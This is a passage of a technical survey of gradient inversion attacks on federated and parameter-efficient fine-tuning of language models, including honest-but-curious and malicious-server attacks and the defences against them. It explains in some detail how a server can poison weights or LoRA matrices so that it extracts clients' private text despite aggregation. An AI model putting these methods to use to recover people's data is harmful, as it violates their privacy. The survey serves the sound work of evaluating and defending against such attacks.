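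Suppose the large model gives "benign" a score of 2.0 and "malignant" 1.6. The small model gave both words 1.0 before fine-tuning, and now gives them 0.5 and 1.7. Adding the small model's changes to the large model's scores gives 1.5 and 2.3, so the answer changes to "malignant", even though the large model's weights have not changed.

In a federated version, clients would train the small model together and upload its updates. The server needs the small model's weights to average the updates, so it has everything an attacker needs. The large model plays no part in the gradient, so if the small model is GPT-2 and clients send full gradients, the server receives the same kind of update that Petrov and colleagues inverted.

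A narrower proxy model has a lower token limit. Using the smallest GPT-2 in place of GPT-2 XL would lower it from 1,600 tokens to 768. But a small model also makes full fine-tuning feasible, and the span check is much more effective against full fine-tuning of a small model than against rank-8 LoRA on a large one.

*CPT* includes the frozen large model in the training of the small one, so that training matches how the models are later used. If the large model runs only on the provider's computers, the client would have to send its texts there to get the logits, and the provider could read them without inverting gradients. Wu, Li and colleagues make the same objection to federated methods that tune prompts for a model accessed through an interface, since the client sends its input to the provider along with the prompt.

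*FedProxy* (2026) puts the trained parameters of a compressed model directly into the large one and compares this with proxy-tuning, which adjusts the large model's logits. Replacing parameters worked better for question answering, while adjusting logits did better on GLUE, a set of language classification tasks. Adjusting logits also requires running two small models alongside the large one whenever it generates text. The choice makes little difference to the client's privacy, since the provider combines the models after receiving the update.

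FedBiOT, FedProxy and federated proxy-tuning appear to have no published inversion tests. For offsite-tuning, the published test covers the upload but not the compression. The argument that these schemes leak therefore rests mainly on the algebra and on attacks against ordinary models that clients trained in the same way.

### Attacking with the wrong weights

Every attack described so far assumes that the attacker knows the weights at which the client computed its gradient. The span check uses them to compute the vector for each candidate token, and gradient matching uses them to compute trial gradients.

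The earlier example in three dimensions shows what happens when the weights are slightly out of date. The client's gradient filled the plane $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = 0$, which contains the true token $(1,0,1)$. Suppose the attacker has an older copy of the model, in which this token's vector is $(1,0,0.9)$. Its distance from the plane is

$$\frac{|1 + 0 - 0.9|}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.058$$

*DAGER*'s threshold of $10^{-5}$ rejects the true token. But the false token $(1,1,0)$ is 1.155 away, 20 times as far, so an attacker who ranks the candidates by distance can still pick out the true one. With unrelated weights, the ranking would be meaningless.

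In ordinary federated fine-tuning, the server sends out the weights at the start of each round, so it knows the client's model exactly until the client takes its first local step. An outsider who intercepts an upload but not the model sent to clients might have only the public pretrained version. If the clients train with LoRA, the outsider can still use that version to compute the first attention layer's inputs exactly for any given text, because the embedding table stays frozen.

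### Evidence from split learning

The closest tests of attackers who do not know the client's weights come from split learning. In this setup, the client runs the first few layers of a model and sends the server each token's activation, which is the vector those layers produce. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The client uses this gradient to update its own layers and does not share the new weights.

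Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, tested an attack called UnSplit under these conditions. The attacker guesses an input and a copy of the client's layers, then adjusts each in turn until they reproduce the activations. Yao and Li adapted the attack to text by starting from the public pretrained weights instead of random ones. They then matched each recovered vector to the nearest entry in the embedding table.

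The attack worked only when the client held a single transformer layer of GPT-2, and only in the first training iteration, when the client's weights were still the public ones. It failed in every later iteration on GPT-2, OPT, Llama and Qwen models, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Yao and Li attribute this to dropout, layer normalisation, the size of the models and the difficulty of reconstructing text. They conclude that split learning protects the client's data as long as the client uses public data in the first iteration.

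Changed weights probably do not explain a failure that begins so early. For full fine-tuning, Yao and Li used AdamW with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the first step moves each weight by roughly that amount. A typical GPT-2 weight is thousands of times larger. The activations should barely change, so UnSplit's search is probably fragile. Yao and Li also left out attacks that train a separate network to turn activations back into text, arguing that the attacker would need data similar to the client's, in which case privacy would already be lost.

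Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, gave their attacker the same public weights and recovered nearly all of the text. The client ran the first six layers of GPT-2 and had fine-tuned the model on 128 Wikipedia passages. The attacker had 32 public passages, about 1,000 tokens in all, and worked as follows:

1. The attacker runs the public passages through the pretrained layers and fits a linear map from activations back to token embeddings.
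2. For each activation from the client, the attacker uses the map to list up to 32 likely tokens.
3. The attacker builds the text from left to right, recomputes the activations of each partial text through the pretrained layers, and keeps the two partial texts that match best.

This recovered 94.20% of the tokens in 256 passages not used for training. When the attacker also used the returned gradients to suggest candidates for the next token, the figure rose to 97.38%, and the share of 32-token passages recovered without error rose from 13.71% to 37.77%.

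Politis and Pappas repeated the attack with the client's actual trained weights, and with a split after the third layer. Across all these settings, the attack recovered between 94.20% and 97.81% of the tokens from activations alone, so knowing the exact weights could add at most 3.6 points. The pretrained copy was close enough that the true token usually ranked first.

The two studies differ in method as well as outcome. Politis and Pappas searched over real tokens and gave their attacker the public passages, whereas UnSplit adjusted continuous vectors. The public passages came from the same collection as the client's texts, which made the attacker's task easier than it would be with, say, public Wikipedia text and private clinic letters. The client had also trained on very little text, so its weights had probably not moved far. Longer training would make the public copy less accurate, but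 these experiments do not measure by how much.

Neither result applies directly to federated gradients. In split learning, each token has its own activation, so there is no token limit and the attacker can rank candidates one position at a time. A federated gradient mixes all the tokens in a batch, so the error from outdated weights could rank false tokens above true ones, particularly in batches near the token limit, where the distances are already small. An outsider with only the public weights therefore has a harder task against federated clients than against split learning. The server avoids this problem because it has the current weights.

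## Local training steps, aggregation and noise

Once local training begins, even the server can't observe a client's exact weights. Most published attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker receives one clean gradient from one client. A deployed system may instead send the result of dozens of local steps, sum the updates from many clients, and clip, perturb or round the values. Extra local steps weaken the best attacks only a little, while summing over clients weakens them much more. Noise can stop a particular attack completely, but it usually doesn't guarantee protection against later ones.

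### Several steps before each upload

Under FedAvg, the server receives a weight change. Dividing it by the learning rate and the number of steps gives the average of the client's gradients, which only approximates the gradient at the starting weights.

For example, a client might train a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, whose gradient is $w-3$. The client starts at $w=1$ and takes three steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients are −2, −1.8 and −1.62, so the server calculates an average of −1.81, which is about 10% smaller in magnitude than the gradient at the starting point. With a learning rate of 0.001, the average is −1.998 and the error is 0.1%. Fine-tuning usually needs small learning rates because the pretrained weights are already close to useful values.

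Gradient matching must either tolerate this error or simulate the client's whole training run. The span check is less sensitive to it. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the client's two tokens lay in the plane $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = 0$. The output gradients change from step to step, but every column of every step's gradient still lies in that plane, and so does the sum. The sum leaves the plane only if the token vectors change. Before the first attention layer, these vectors depend only on the embedding table and any normalisation that follows it, so they stay fixed if the client freezes those. Before the second attention layer, they also depend on the first layer's weights, which the client is training.

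Petrov and colleagues tested *DAGER* on clients that trained GPT-2 on 16 film reviews. By default, each client made ten passes over the reviews in mini-batches of four, 40 steps in all, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. They then varied one setting at a time:

| Setting varied | Values | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 98.4, 97.3, 95.4, 96.0 |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$, $5\times10^{-4}$ | 99.8, 95.4, 84.2 |
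| Reviews per mini-batch | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 93.2, 95.4, 98.6, 100 |

Even 80 steps barely affected the attack. The learning rate mattered most, as the toy example suggests, but Petrov and colleagues argue that training usually doesn't converge at rates of $10^{-3}$ and above.

In this test, the client trained repeatedly on the same 16 reviews, which contain roughly 400 tokens in total. A client that took 40 steps on new reviews each time would train on 160 reviews, or about 4,000 tokens, five times GPT-2's width. The amount of distinct text behind an upload therefore protects the client much more than the number of steps.

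The theory of Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their counting theorem covers the whole local training run, and further passes over the same batch change neither the number of unknowns nor the number of values in the update. Their separate limit on leakage does not include the number of passes. More passes only raise the amount of distortion the client must introduce before the limit applies.

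Shrikanth and colleagues report that their recovery rate did not change across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. However, their verification step tolerates a mismatch of only about 0.005 between a candidate's gradient and the observed one, so an unchanged rate suggests that the weights hardly moved in those runs. This weakens the result as evidence that recovery withstands local training.

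The server's optimiser made a bigger difference. With FedAdam, the server feeds the average gradient into Adam, which adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. In the first round, nearly every weight moves by about the same amount, so the other clients learn little more than the sign of each gradient entry. Exact recovery fell from 100 of 128 sentences to none. But the server still has the unscaled average, so FedAdam protects clients only from one another. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed around the server's optimiser might succeed.

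A client that runs Adam locally would create the same difficulty for the server. In the three-dimensional example, the client's gradient had the columns $(1,1,2)$, $(2,-1,1)$ and $(1,2,3)$. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$. These span a different plane, which contains the true token $(1,0,1)$ but is 0.71 away from both the other true token, $(0,1,1)$, and the false token $(1,1,0)$. Petrov and colleagues assume plain gradient descent in their analysis of FedAvg, but Adam and its variants are common choices for fine-tuning, so the results may overstate the risk to clients that use them.

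### Dropout and frozen embeddings

In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, the source of the GRAB attack, "practical" refers to training with frozen embedding tables and active dropout. Clients still send one gradient after one step, so the results don't apply to local training with multiple steps.

The GRAB attack also tries to recover the dropout mask, the pattern of values that the client set to zero. The attacker starts from a random mask and adjusts its entries, between 0 and 1, together with the dummy text and labels. After 2,000 adjustment steps, a beam search rearranges the recovered words, and the two stages alternate for up to five rounds.

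On BERT, with one CoLA sentence and 10% dropout, GRAB scored 87.7 on ROUGE-1 and 64.3 on ROUGE-2. Without mask recovery it scored 76.9 and 49.5, and LAMP scored 75.9 and 36.4. Mask recovery helped more on the large version of BERT, which has more dropout layers, raising GRAB's ROUGE-1 from 14.3 to 70.2. Increasing the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4 weakened the attack but was not a usable defense, because the model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance, fell from 0.77 to 0.

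Active dropout does hurt LAMP, as Wang and Li said, but a better attack, GRAB, recovers most of the lost performance, at least on small batches. GRAB also did nearly as well when the attacker had to work out the labels and sentence lengths instead of knowing them.

Larger batches steadily weakened the attack, with ROUGE-1 falling from 54.9 for 32 sentences to 39.7 for 128. The scoring method inflated the last figure, which looks impressive because 128 CoLA sentences have more tokens than BERT's width of 768. GRAB's scoring compared each original with every reconstruction in the batch and kept the best match, and one reconstruction could count several times. Among 128 short English sentences, some will share words such as "the" and "is" by chance. The ROUGE-2 score of 13.6 is harder to reach by chance and gives a better idea of how much text the attacker could use.

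### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, clients hide their updates behind random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clinics hold the values 5, 2 and −4 for one entry of the gradient. Each pair of clinics secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Let the numbers be 17 for the first and second clinics, 8 for the first and third, and −6 for the second and third. The clinics send

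$$5 + 17 + 8 = 30, \qquad 2 - 17 - 6 = -21, \qquad -4 - 8 + 6 = -6$$

The server adds these up and gets 3, the correct total, but the individual messages tell it nothing. (Real protocols use modular arithmetic and also have to handle clients that drop out halfway.)

The sum of the clients' gradients is the gradient of one large batch containing every client's texts, so the server has roughly the same information as another client. With ten clinics of equal size, the batch has ten times as many tokens, which can exceed the token limit or, with LoRA, leave more unknowns than equations.

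Even far above the token limit, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered some sentences exactly from the sum of clients' updates, and they warn against treating aggregation alone as a guarantee. The attacker does not learn which client wrote a sentence, but this protects little if the sentence contains a name or an address. Aggregation protects even less in a small federation. With only two clinics, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's exactly, as can a server that colludes with one of them.

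The averaging formula implies that several clients are equivalent to one larger batch, but GRAB's test of this is unconvincing. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* compares one client with five and finds similar scores at every batch size, even slightly higher ones with five clients. If the attacker had seen only the sum of the five clients' gradients, the batch would have been five times as large and the scores should have dropped. The attacker probably still saw the victim's gradient separately, so the test does not measure the effect of secure aggregation.

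### Clipping and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the output would have been almost as likely without that person's data, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The limit holds whatever method the attacker uses and however much they already know.

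The standard way to achieve differential privacy is DP-SGD. The client clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$, then adds random noise scaled in proportion to $C$. Clipping limits how much any example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

Clipping alone provides no protection. Shrinking a gradient from length 10 to length 1 divides every entry by ten, so the columns still point in the same directions. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered the same 100 of 128 sentences with and without clipping. Clipping each example separately changes its weight in the sum, but the columns remain combinations of the same token vectors.

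Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) describes an $\varepsilon$ of 10 as a reasonable guarantee and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 as a strong one, provided that $\delta$ is small. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the attacker's chance of guessing a fact about someone can grow by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, which is 2.7 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and about 22,000 for an $\varepsilon$ of 10. Even the larger factor can still be a useful limit on reconstruction, because the attacker's initial chance of success is very small. For example, an attacker with no other information has a one in ten billion chance of guessing a ten-digit phone number, and with an $\varepsilon$ of 10, seeing the output could raise that to at most about one in 450,000.

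### Noise that stops one attack

Noise far too weak to provide such a guarantee can still defeat an attack. When Shrikanth and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the gradient, exact recovery dropped from 78.1% to zero at every noise level they tried. But they did not calculate $\varepsilon$, and their attack is unusually sensitive to noise because its word list depends on exact zeros in the embedding gradient, which noise makes nonzero. An attacker could instead rank the rows by size, as Shrikanth and colleagues did for GPT-2, and loosen the tolerance for accepting sentences. How well that would work is unknown.

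GRAB kept working at almost every noise level tested. The attacker notices that the client's gradient has an unexpected length and rescales the trial gradients to match. The client trained on 8,551 CoLA sentences with DP-SGD. At the lowest noise level, 0.001, the model's correlation score was 0.74, against 0.77 without noise, and $\varepsilon$ was $1.1\times10^{10}$. At the highest level, 0.05, the noise had ruined the model, with a score of 0.25, but $\varepsilon$ was still 2.37 million. Under that guarantee, an attacker's chances could grow by a factor of $e^{2{,}370{,}000}$, so it provided no meaningful formal privacy.

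Pruning also failed to stop GRAB. When the client set 99% of its gradient entries to zero, the attacker copied the pattern of zeros onto the trial gradients and still scored 85.9 on ROUGE-1, almost as high as without pruning. LAMP scored zero in the same test.

The tests in *TIGER* give the clearest picture of how noise and batch size interact. They used Gemma-3-4B, texts of 16 tokens, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every gradient entry. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

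| Texts in the batch | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

*DAGER* scored zero at every non-zero noise level, even with a single text. A client that tested its noise only against *DAGER* would have wrongly concluded that $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ was safe, although the newer attack recovers most of the text at that level. Noise protects encoders better. On EmbeddingGemma, noise of $10^{-5}$ lowered the newer attack's ROUGE-1 from 90.8 to 48.1 on one text and from 60.3 to 22.3 on 16 texts, which is no better than LAMP.

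The developers tested these attacks only with noise that does not harm the model. When they fine-tuned Gemma on questions about fictional facts, its accuracy barely changed until $\sigma$ exceeded $10^{-2}$, ten times the highest noise level in the table. A client could apparently add much more noise than these tests used with little loss of accuracy, which would presumably reduce recovery further.

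*TIGER* describes these results as the first successful reconstructions against defences based on differential privacy. This is an overstatement because the client added noise without clipping, and noise of a fixed size gives no guarantee if a single example's gradient can be arbitrarily large. A rough comparison is DP-SGD that clips each example's gradient to a maximum length of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, a typical order of magnitude for a meaningful guarantee. In the average of $n$ examples, the noise on each entry then has a standard deviation of $1/n$. For the batch of eight, that is 0.125, more than 100 times the highest level in the table and well into the range where Gemma's accuracy suffers. With 100 examples it falls to 0.01. Formal guarantees therefore need much less noise in the average when a federation combines many contributions before adding noise.

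Noise that the server adds after averaging protects clients' data from anyone who receives the new model, including other clients, but not from the server, which has already seen the clean updates. To protect against the server, clients have to add the noise themselves, either in full or in smaller amounts combined with secure aggregation.

### Rounding

Rounding disturbs a gradient less than noise does. In BF16, the error is at most about 0.4% of each entry, and an entry that is exactly zero stays zero, so the embedding gradient still shows which words were used. Noise of a fixed size obscures small entries and makes zero entries nonzero.

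BF16 gradients defeated *DAGER*, but with a batch of four texts they lowered the score of the attack in *TIGER* only from 99.1 to 94.5 on Gemma and from 72.2 to 65.5 on EmbeddingGemma, where the texts were twice as long. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 103 sentences instead of 100 when they switched to a faster, less precise mode of matrix multiplication, a difference within the variation between runs, but they did not test gradients stored in 16 bits. Clients that round their updates to save bandwidth should not rely on the rounding for privacy.

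### What deployed systems use

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google combines federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy for the language models in Gboard, its keyboard app, where federated learning has run for years. By February 2024, all of Gboard's neural models for predicting the next word had formal differential privacy guarantees, and Google required them for all future launches of Gboard language models trained on user data. According to Google Research, this covered more than 30 models in at least seven languages and 15 countries, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$. The weakest guarantee, with $\varepsilon = 13.69$, misses Google's own benchmark of 10, but it still limits the chance of guessing a ten-digit phone number to about one in 11,000.

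The guarantee applies to each user, so it covers everything a person typed. The GRAB experiment protected each sentence separately, so someone who had written 20 sentences would have been less well protected.

Google's more recent systems rely on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. Outsiders can check the code that runs in them, and the machine's operator cannot read their contents. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes using them to find new words that Gboard users type, within a framework that also applies to machine learning. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines such hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol, but for collecting statistics, not training models.

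In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a federated learning system with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. It moves computation from the devices to the server, which Google says improves speed, accuracy and the range of devices that can take part. If gradients exist only inside sealed hardware, the server's operator never sees an individual update to invert and can attack only the finished model. Clients then have to trust the hardware and the code that runs on it.

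Gboard is a poor guide to fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model across ten hospitals. Its models are small enough to run on a phone, and it can draw on a very large number of users, so the noise doesn't degrade the models too much. Ten hospitals are too few to hide any one hospital's contribution in the average. They could still protect individual patients if each hospital ran DP-SGD on its own letters, with the noise spread over as many letters as possible. A patient with many letters would need protection for all of them together.

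## Servers that tamper with the model

An honest-but-curious server has to work with whatever gradient the client's training produces. A malicious server can choose the weights at which the client computes that gradient so that the contributions of individual tokens stay separate in the sum, which makes large batches much less effective at protecting the text.

### How changed weights keep tokens apart

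The gradient of a linear layer sums the vectors of all the tokens that passed through it. If the layer is followed by ReLU, each neuron's gradient includes only the tokens that activate it, meaning those that give it a value above zero. In ordinary training, the sets of tokens that activate different neurons overlap haphazardly. A malicious server can instead make many neurons measure the same property of a token's vector but activate at different thresholds. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds then sum the same tokens except those that fall between the thresholds, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only those.

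In the earlier three-dimensional example, adding the token $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ made the tokens span the whole space, so the span check no longer worked. Suppose the server's neurons all measure $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, which gives 1, 4 and 5 for these three tokens, and the tokens' output gradients are 3, 2 and −1, respectively.

| Threshold | Tokens that activate the neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
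|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all three | $(5,-1,1)$ | 4 |
| 3 | $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ | $(2,-1,1)$ | 1 |
| 4.5 | $(0,1,1)$ | $(0,-1,-1)$ | −1 |

The second row minus the third is $(2,0,2)$, and dividing this by the bias difference of 2 gives the token $(1,0,1)$ exactly. The first row minus the second gives $(1,0,0)$ in the same way. The attacker recovers all three tokens without searching a vocabulary, so the method also works on images. It requires each token to have the same output gradient at every neuron, which the server arranges by altering later weights.

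If two tokens fall between the same pair of thresholds, the attacker gets a mixture. With $n$ tokens spread evenly over $k$ intervals, the chance that a given token has an interval to itself is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-n/k}$$

Recovery declines gradually as the batch grows and does not collapse at $b = d$. The server can raise $k$ by using neurons in many layers.

### Decepticons and targeted extraction

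Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to language models in *Decepticons*. They spread the thresholds over the feed-forward steps of all layers, which together have 36,864 neurons in the smallest GPT-2. They also altered the attention weights so that every token's vector carries a copy of part of its sentence's first token. This copy survives averaging, so the attacker can use it as a label to group the recovered vectors by sentence. The attacker then orders the vectors by their position vectors and matches them to the word list from the embedding gradient.

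With GPT-2, the attack put over 90% of tokens in the right position for single Wikipedia texts of more than 1,000 tokens, while TAG, the gradient-matching attack, fell below 20% on a small three-layer model almost as soon as texts grew beyond a few words. For one article of 6,000 tokens, nearly eight times the token limit for the span check, the attack placed 84% correctly after the article was split into several sequences. The formula above predicts 85%, but the close match is partly luck, since for 512 tokens the formula gives 99% and the attack reached 93%. When the update averaged texts of 32 tokens from more than 100 users, the attacker still recovered almost all the words and put more than half in the right place.

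Fowl and colleagues point out that an early version of Google's keyboard training used about 400 sentences of four words per user, which is well within this range. Their tests used randomly initialised models and a single gradient from each user. Most tests also had dropout switched off. When the server could not switch it off, accuracy at 512 tokens fell from 93% to 81%.

With enough tokens, the intervals fill up and most of what the attacker recovers is mixed. In *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning*, Chu, Geiping and colleagues (2023) avoid this by targeting only the sentences the attacker wants. They alter the weights so that the model selects sequences containing a chosen phrase, such as "my credit card number is", and writes them into the gradient. The attack then depends on how many sentences contain the phrase, and a million other sentences in the average do it little harm if the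 model suppresses their traces. Chu and colleagues report that it works under extremely large aggregation, where attacks that try to recover everything fail.

### Poisoned adapters

Both attacks assume that clients train the full model. With PEFT, the server can also tamper with the frozen model that clients download.

*Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes PEFTLeak, an attack that targets adapters in a vision transformer. The model cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch like a token. The server alters the frozen layers so that patches pass through them almost unchanged, and sets thresholds in the adapters. A single adapter has too few neurons for a large batch, so each adapter covers a different range of thresholds or a different position in the image. The server needs public images to choose suitable thresholds.

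The model, ViT-B/16, has two adapters in each of its 12 layers, which makes 1,536 neurons with a bottleneck of 64. The attacker recovered 110 of 128 patches from a batch of 32 small photographs, and up to 72.6% of the 512 patches from a batch of 128, close to the 72% given by the formula. With a bottleneck of eight neurons, the attacker recovered only one patch of an image per round, but had the entire image after five rounds with new thresholds each time. A small adapter therefore delays the attack but does not prevent it if the client keeps training on the same data.

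The results on larger photographs are harder to interpret. The paper reports recovering 62.6% of the patches from a batch of 64 images with 196 patches each. That would be about 7,850 patches, five times the number of neurons, so the test must have used several rounds or larger adapters, or counted only some of the patches.

### Poisoned LoRA

Thresholds do not work on LoRA, because no activation function follows the thin matrices. In MineGrad, Sami and colleagues use position vectors instead. Each column of a LoRA gradient normally mixes all the tokens, but the server makes the position vectors so large and distinctive that the token at one chosen position dominates each column. The server also alters the frozen layers so that tokens reach every layer unmixed.

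In an untampered model, each layer receives different vectors, so the attacker can't simply pool the gradients of all the layers to get around a low rank. The poisoned model makes this possible by giving every layer the same vectors. At rank 4, four layers reveal 16 positions, and eight layers reveal 32. The number of token positions can therefore exceed the rank of one matrix, but not the total number of columns in the matrices the server uses.

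Sami and colleagues tested this on text classification, mostly at rank 4 with texts of 16 tokens. They recovered single texts perfectly or almost perfectly from RoBERTa and the standard BERT, and with a ROUGE-L of 91 to 94 from the large BERT. They recovered over 99% of the tokens from GPT-2. *DAGER* did much worse on the same task once the rank fell below 16. When the texts were 32 tokens long and the attack used the same four layers, it recovered about 79% of the 16 tokens it targeted.

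Larger batches did weaken both PEFT attacks, as these recovery rates show:

| Batch size | PEFTLeak, patches of large photographs | MineGrad, tokens in five text collections |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 98–100% |
| 16 | 85% | 86–91% |
| 32 | 73% | 60–66% |
| 64 | 63% | 42–52% |

A batch of 64 texts of 16 tokens has 1,024 tokens, 256 times the rank, so recovering nearly half of them is a serious leak. But the MineGrad column overstates how much an attacker could read. For a batch, the gradient gives the average of the word vectors at each position, and the attacker looks up the words that best match that average. With eight texts, this yields eight possible words for each position but doesn't show which words belong to the same text. If each text has 16 tokens, there are about 280 trillion possible combinations. The attacker would have to narrow these down with a language model or with sentence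 labels like those in *Decepticons*, and Sami and colleagues used neither.

Secure aggregation did not stop the attack, because the server sends poisoned LoRA matrices to its target and all-zero matrices to everyone else. When both of a user's LoRA matrices are zero, their gradients are also zero, so the sum contains only the target's update. With 100 users, the server still recovered all 16 tokens of the target's text.

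Adam would hinder an attacker who uses the span check, but it made no difference to this attack when the client took one local step, because the signs of the gradient were enough to identify each token. Pruning 99% of the gradient entries also had no effect. Dropout of 10% in the attention step lowered recovery to 92–95%.

The attack worked despite noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, far more than honest-server attacks tolerate, because the altered weights also inflate the gradient. It failed when the client clipped its gradient to a length of 1. An attacker might be able to undo this rescaling, so DP-SGD is a more dependable defence. It adds noise after clipping, which removes the advantage of an inflated gradient.

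### Must the server misbehave?

All these attacks need a server that breaks the protocol, which is the obvious objection to them. A company or hospital network that runs federated training would risk its reputation by tampering with the model, which is much harder to explain away than inspecting the updates it receives.

Fowl and colleagues reply that a server that tampers with the model is about as realistic as an honest-but-curious one, since any operator who wants the data could send one altered set of weights. A single employee, a temporary intruder, or someone who intercepts the connection could also do it without the operator's involvement, and the next unaltered update would overwrite the evidence.

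A server's risk of being caught tampering depends on the client. A server can read an update without leaving a trace, but it has to send an altered model to the victim's own computer, where the client can keep a copy or a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) as evidence. This may deter tampering when the clients are hospitals bound by contracts, but it means less to a phone user whose device trains overnight.

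### Can a client detect the change?

In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) extend their scepticism about gradient inversion to malicious servers, arguing that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and stealthy.

1. If the server adds layers, the standard functions for loading weights either report an error or ignore them.
2. If it sets weights by hand, it leaves patterns such as identical neurons, evenly ordered biases or disabled attention.
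3. If it trains the malicious weights instead, the client's own training steps soon overwrite them.

Wang and Li's third reason concerns SEER, an attack from *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023). That paper showed that clients could detect all earlier attacks. In SEER, which is designed to escape detection, the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the rest of the batch. Language models use other kinds of normalisation, so SEER does not threaten them in its present form. But this reply does not apply to the attacks already designed for text, such as *Decepticons*, which needs no batch normalisation.

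The argument about local steps is also weaker for language models. As Fowl and colleagues note, the server usually sets the clients' learning rate, and with a tiny rate many steps have about the same effect as one. Under PEFT, clients never update the frozen weights, so local training cannot repair those the server has poisoned.

The remaining defense is inspection, which Fowl and colleagues do not trust because an attacker can always alter the patterns a defender looks for. For example, the attacker could add a little noise to the duplicated weights or spread the change over more weights.

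Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran the broadest test. Their client looks for neurons that are too similar, weights with too little variety and suspiciously regular biases. It also compares the new model's losses and gradients on its own data with those of the last model it trained. They tried four attacks, including SEER, in 22 settings with 10 or 100 clients, and the checks caught every attack in every setting.

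The checks had a false alarm rate close to zero in most settings, but in one with 10 clients they rejected 34% of the untampered models. At that rate, a client would needlessly sit out about 68 of 200 rounds. Looser thresholds cut the rate to 4%, and the checks still caught nearly every attack.

Wang and Li propose a detector that takes five trial steps on 128 of the client's examples before real training starts and checks for abnormal jumps in the weights. This takes less than a second. They demonstrated it on one image model, ResNet-18, against *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (2022), an attack that alters the final classifier so that one example dominates the average. The shift in the biases scored almost $10^{11}$, while scores for an honest model peaked below 4,000.

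Both detection studies tested image classifiers, and neither tried an attacker who knew about the checks and trained the model to pass them. Sami and colleagues did not test whether clients can detect MineGrad. Detection would probably be easy, since the poisoned model contains whole matrices of zeros and position vectors far larger than the word vectors. But checks made for image models would need adjusting, because one of LoRA's thin matrices is also all zeros at the start of honest training.

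### Does the model still work?

A model rebuilt to copy its inputs into the gradient performs poorly at its task. MineGrad is not designed to preserve accuracy, and its classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class regardless of the text. A client that tested the model on a few labelled examples would notice.

Sami and colleagues reply that federated training usually runs in the background with nobody watching the loss, and that the attack needs only one round. The server therefore has the text before anyone notices the poor results. This is a good answer for phones, but a clinic that fine-tunes a model for its own use has good reason to test it first. The test protects the text only if the clinic runs it before the first upload.

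The objection also applies more strongly to attacks on PEFT than to the older attacks. The server in *Decepticons* can send bad weights in one round and good ones in the next. In PEFTLeak and MineGrad, the server poisons the frozen model, which the client receives at the start and keeps using, so the damage stays visible unless the server finds a pretext to replace the model. An attacker might avoid the damage altogether. Sami and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Feng and Tramèr on full fine-tuning that preserves training performance, and leave a LoRA version to future work.

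### Checking against a published model

A client can rule out some tampering without knowing what to look for. If the frozen model is supposed to be LLaMA-2 7B, the client can download it directly from Meta, or compare the hash of the server's file with that of the published one, since changing even a single weight changes the hash. Either step would block PEFTLeak and MineGrad as designed, because both depend on altered frozen layers. Sami and colleagues say that users often skip such checks, and call for formal ways to authenticate models.

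The server would still control the adapters or LoRA matrices. For the first round, clients can generate these from a shared random seed. After that, they have no published reference to check against, because the correct values depend on everyone's updates. Clients can compare hashes, which would expose a server that sends poisoned matrices to one client and zeros to the rest, but not one that sends the same altered matrices to everyone.

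Full fine-tuning is harder to check, because the whole model changes every round and a client can compare only the first round's weights with a published checkpoint. If the provider keeps its model private, as in offsite-tuning, the client has no public copy to compare at any stage. The client can inspect the weights and test the model on its own data, or clip its gradients and add enough noise that the server's choice of weights matters much less.
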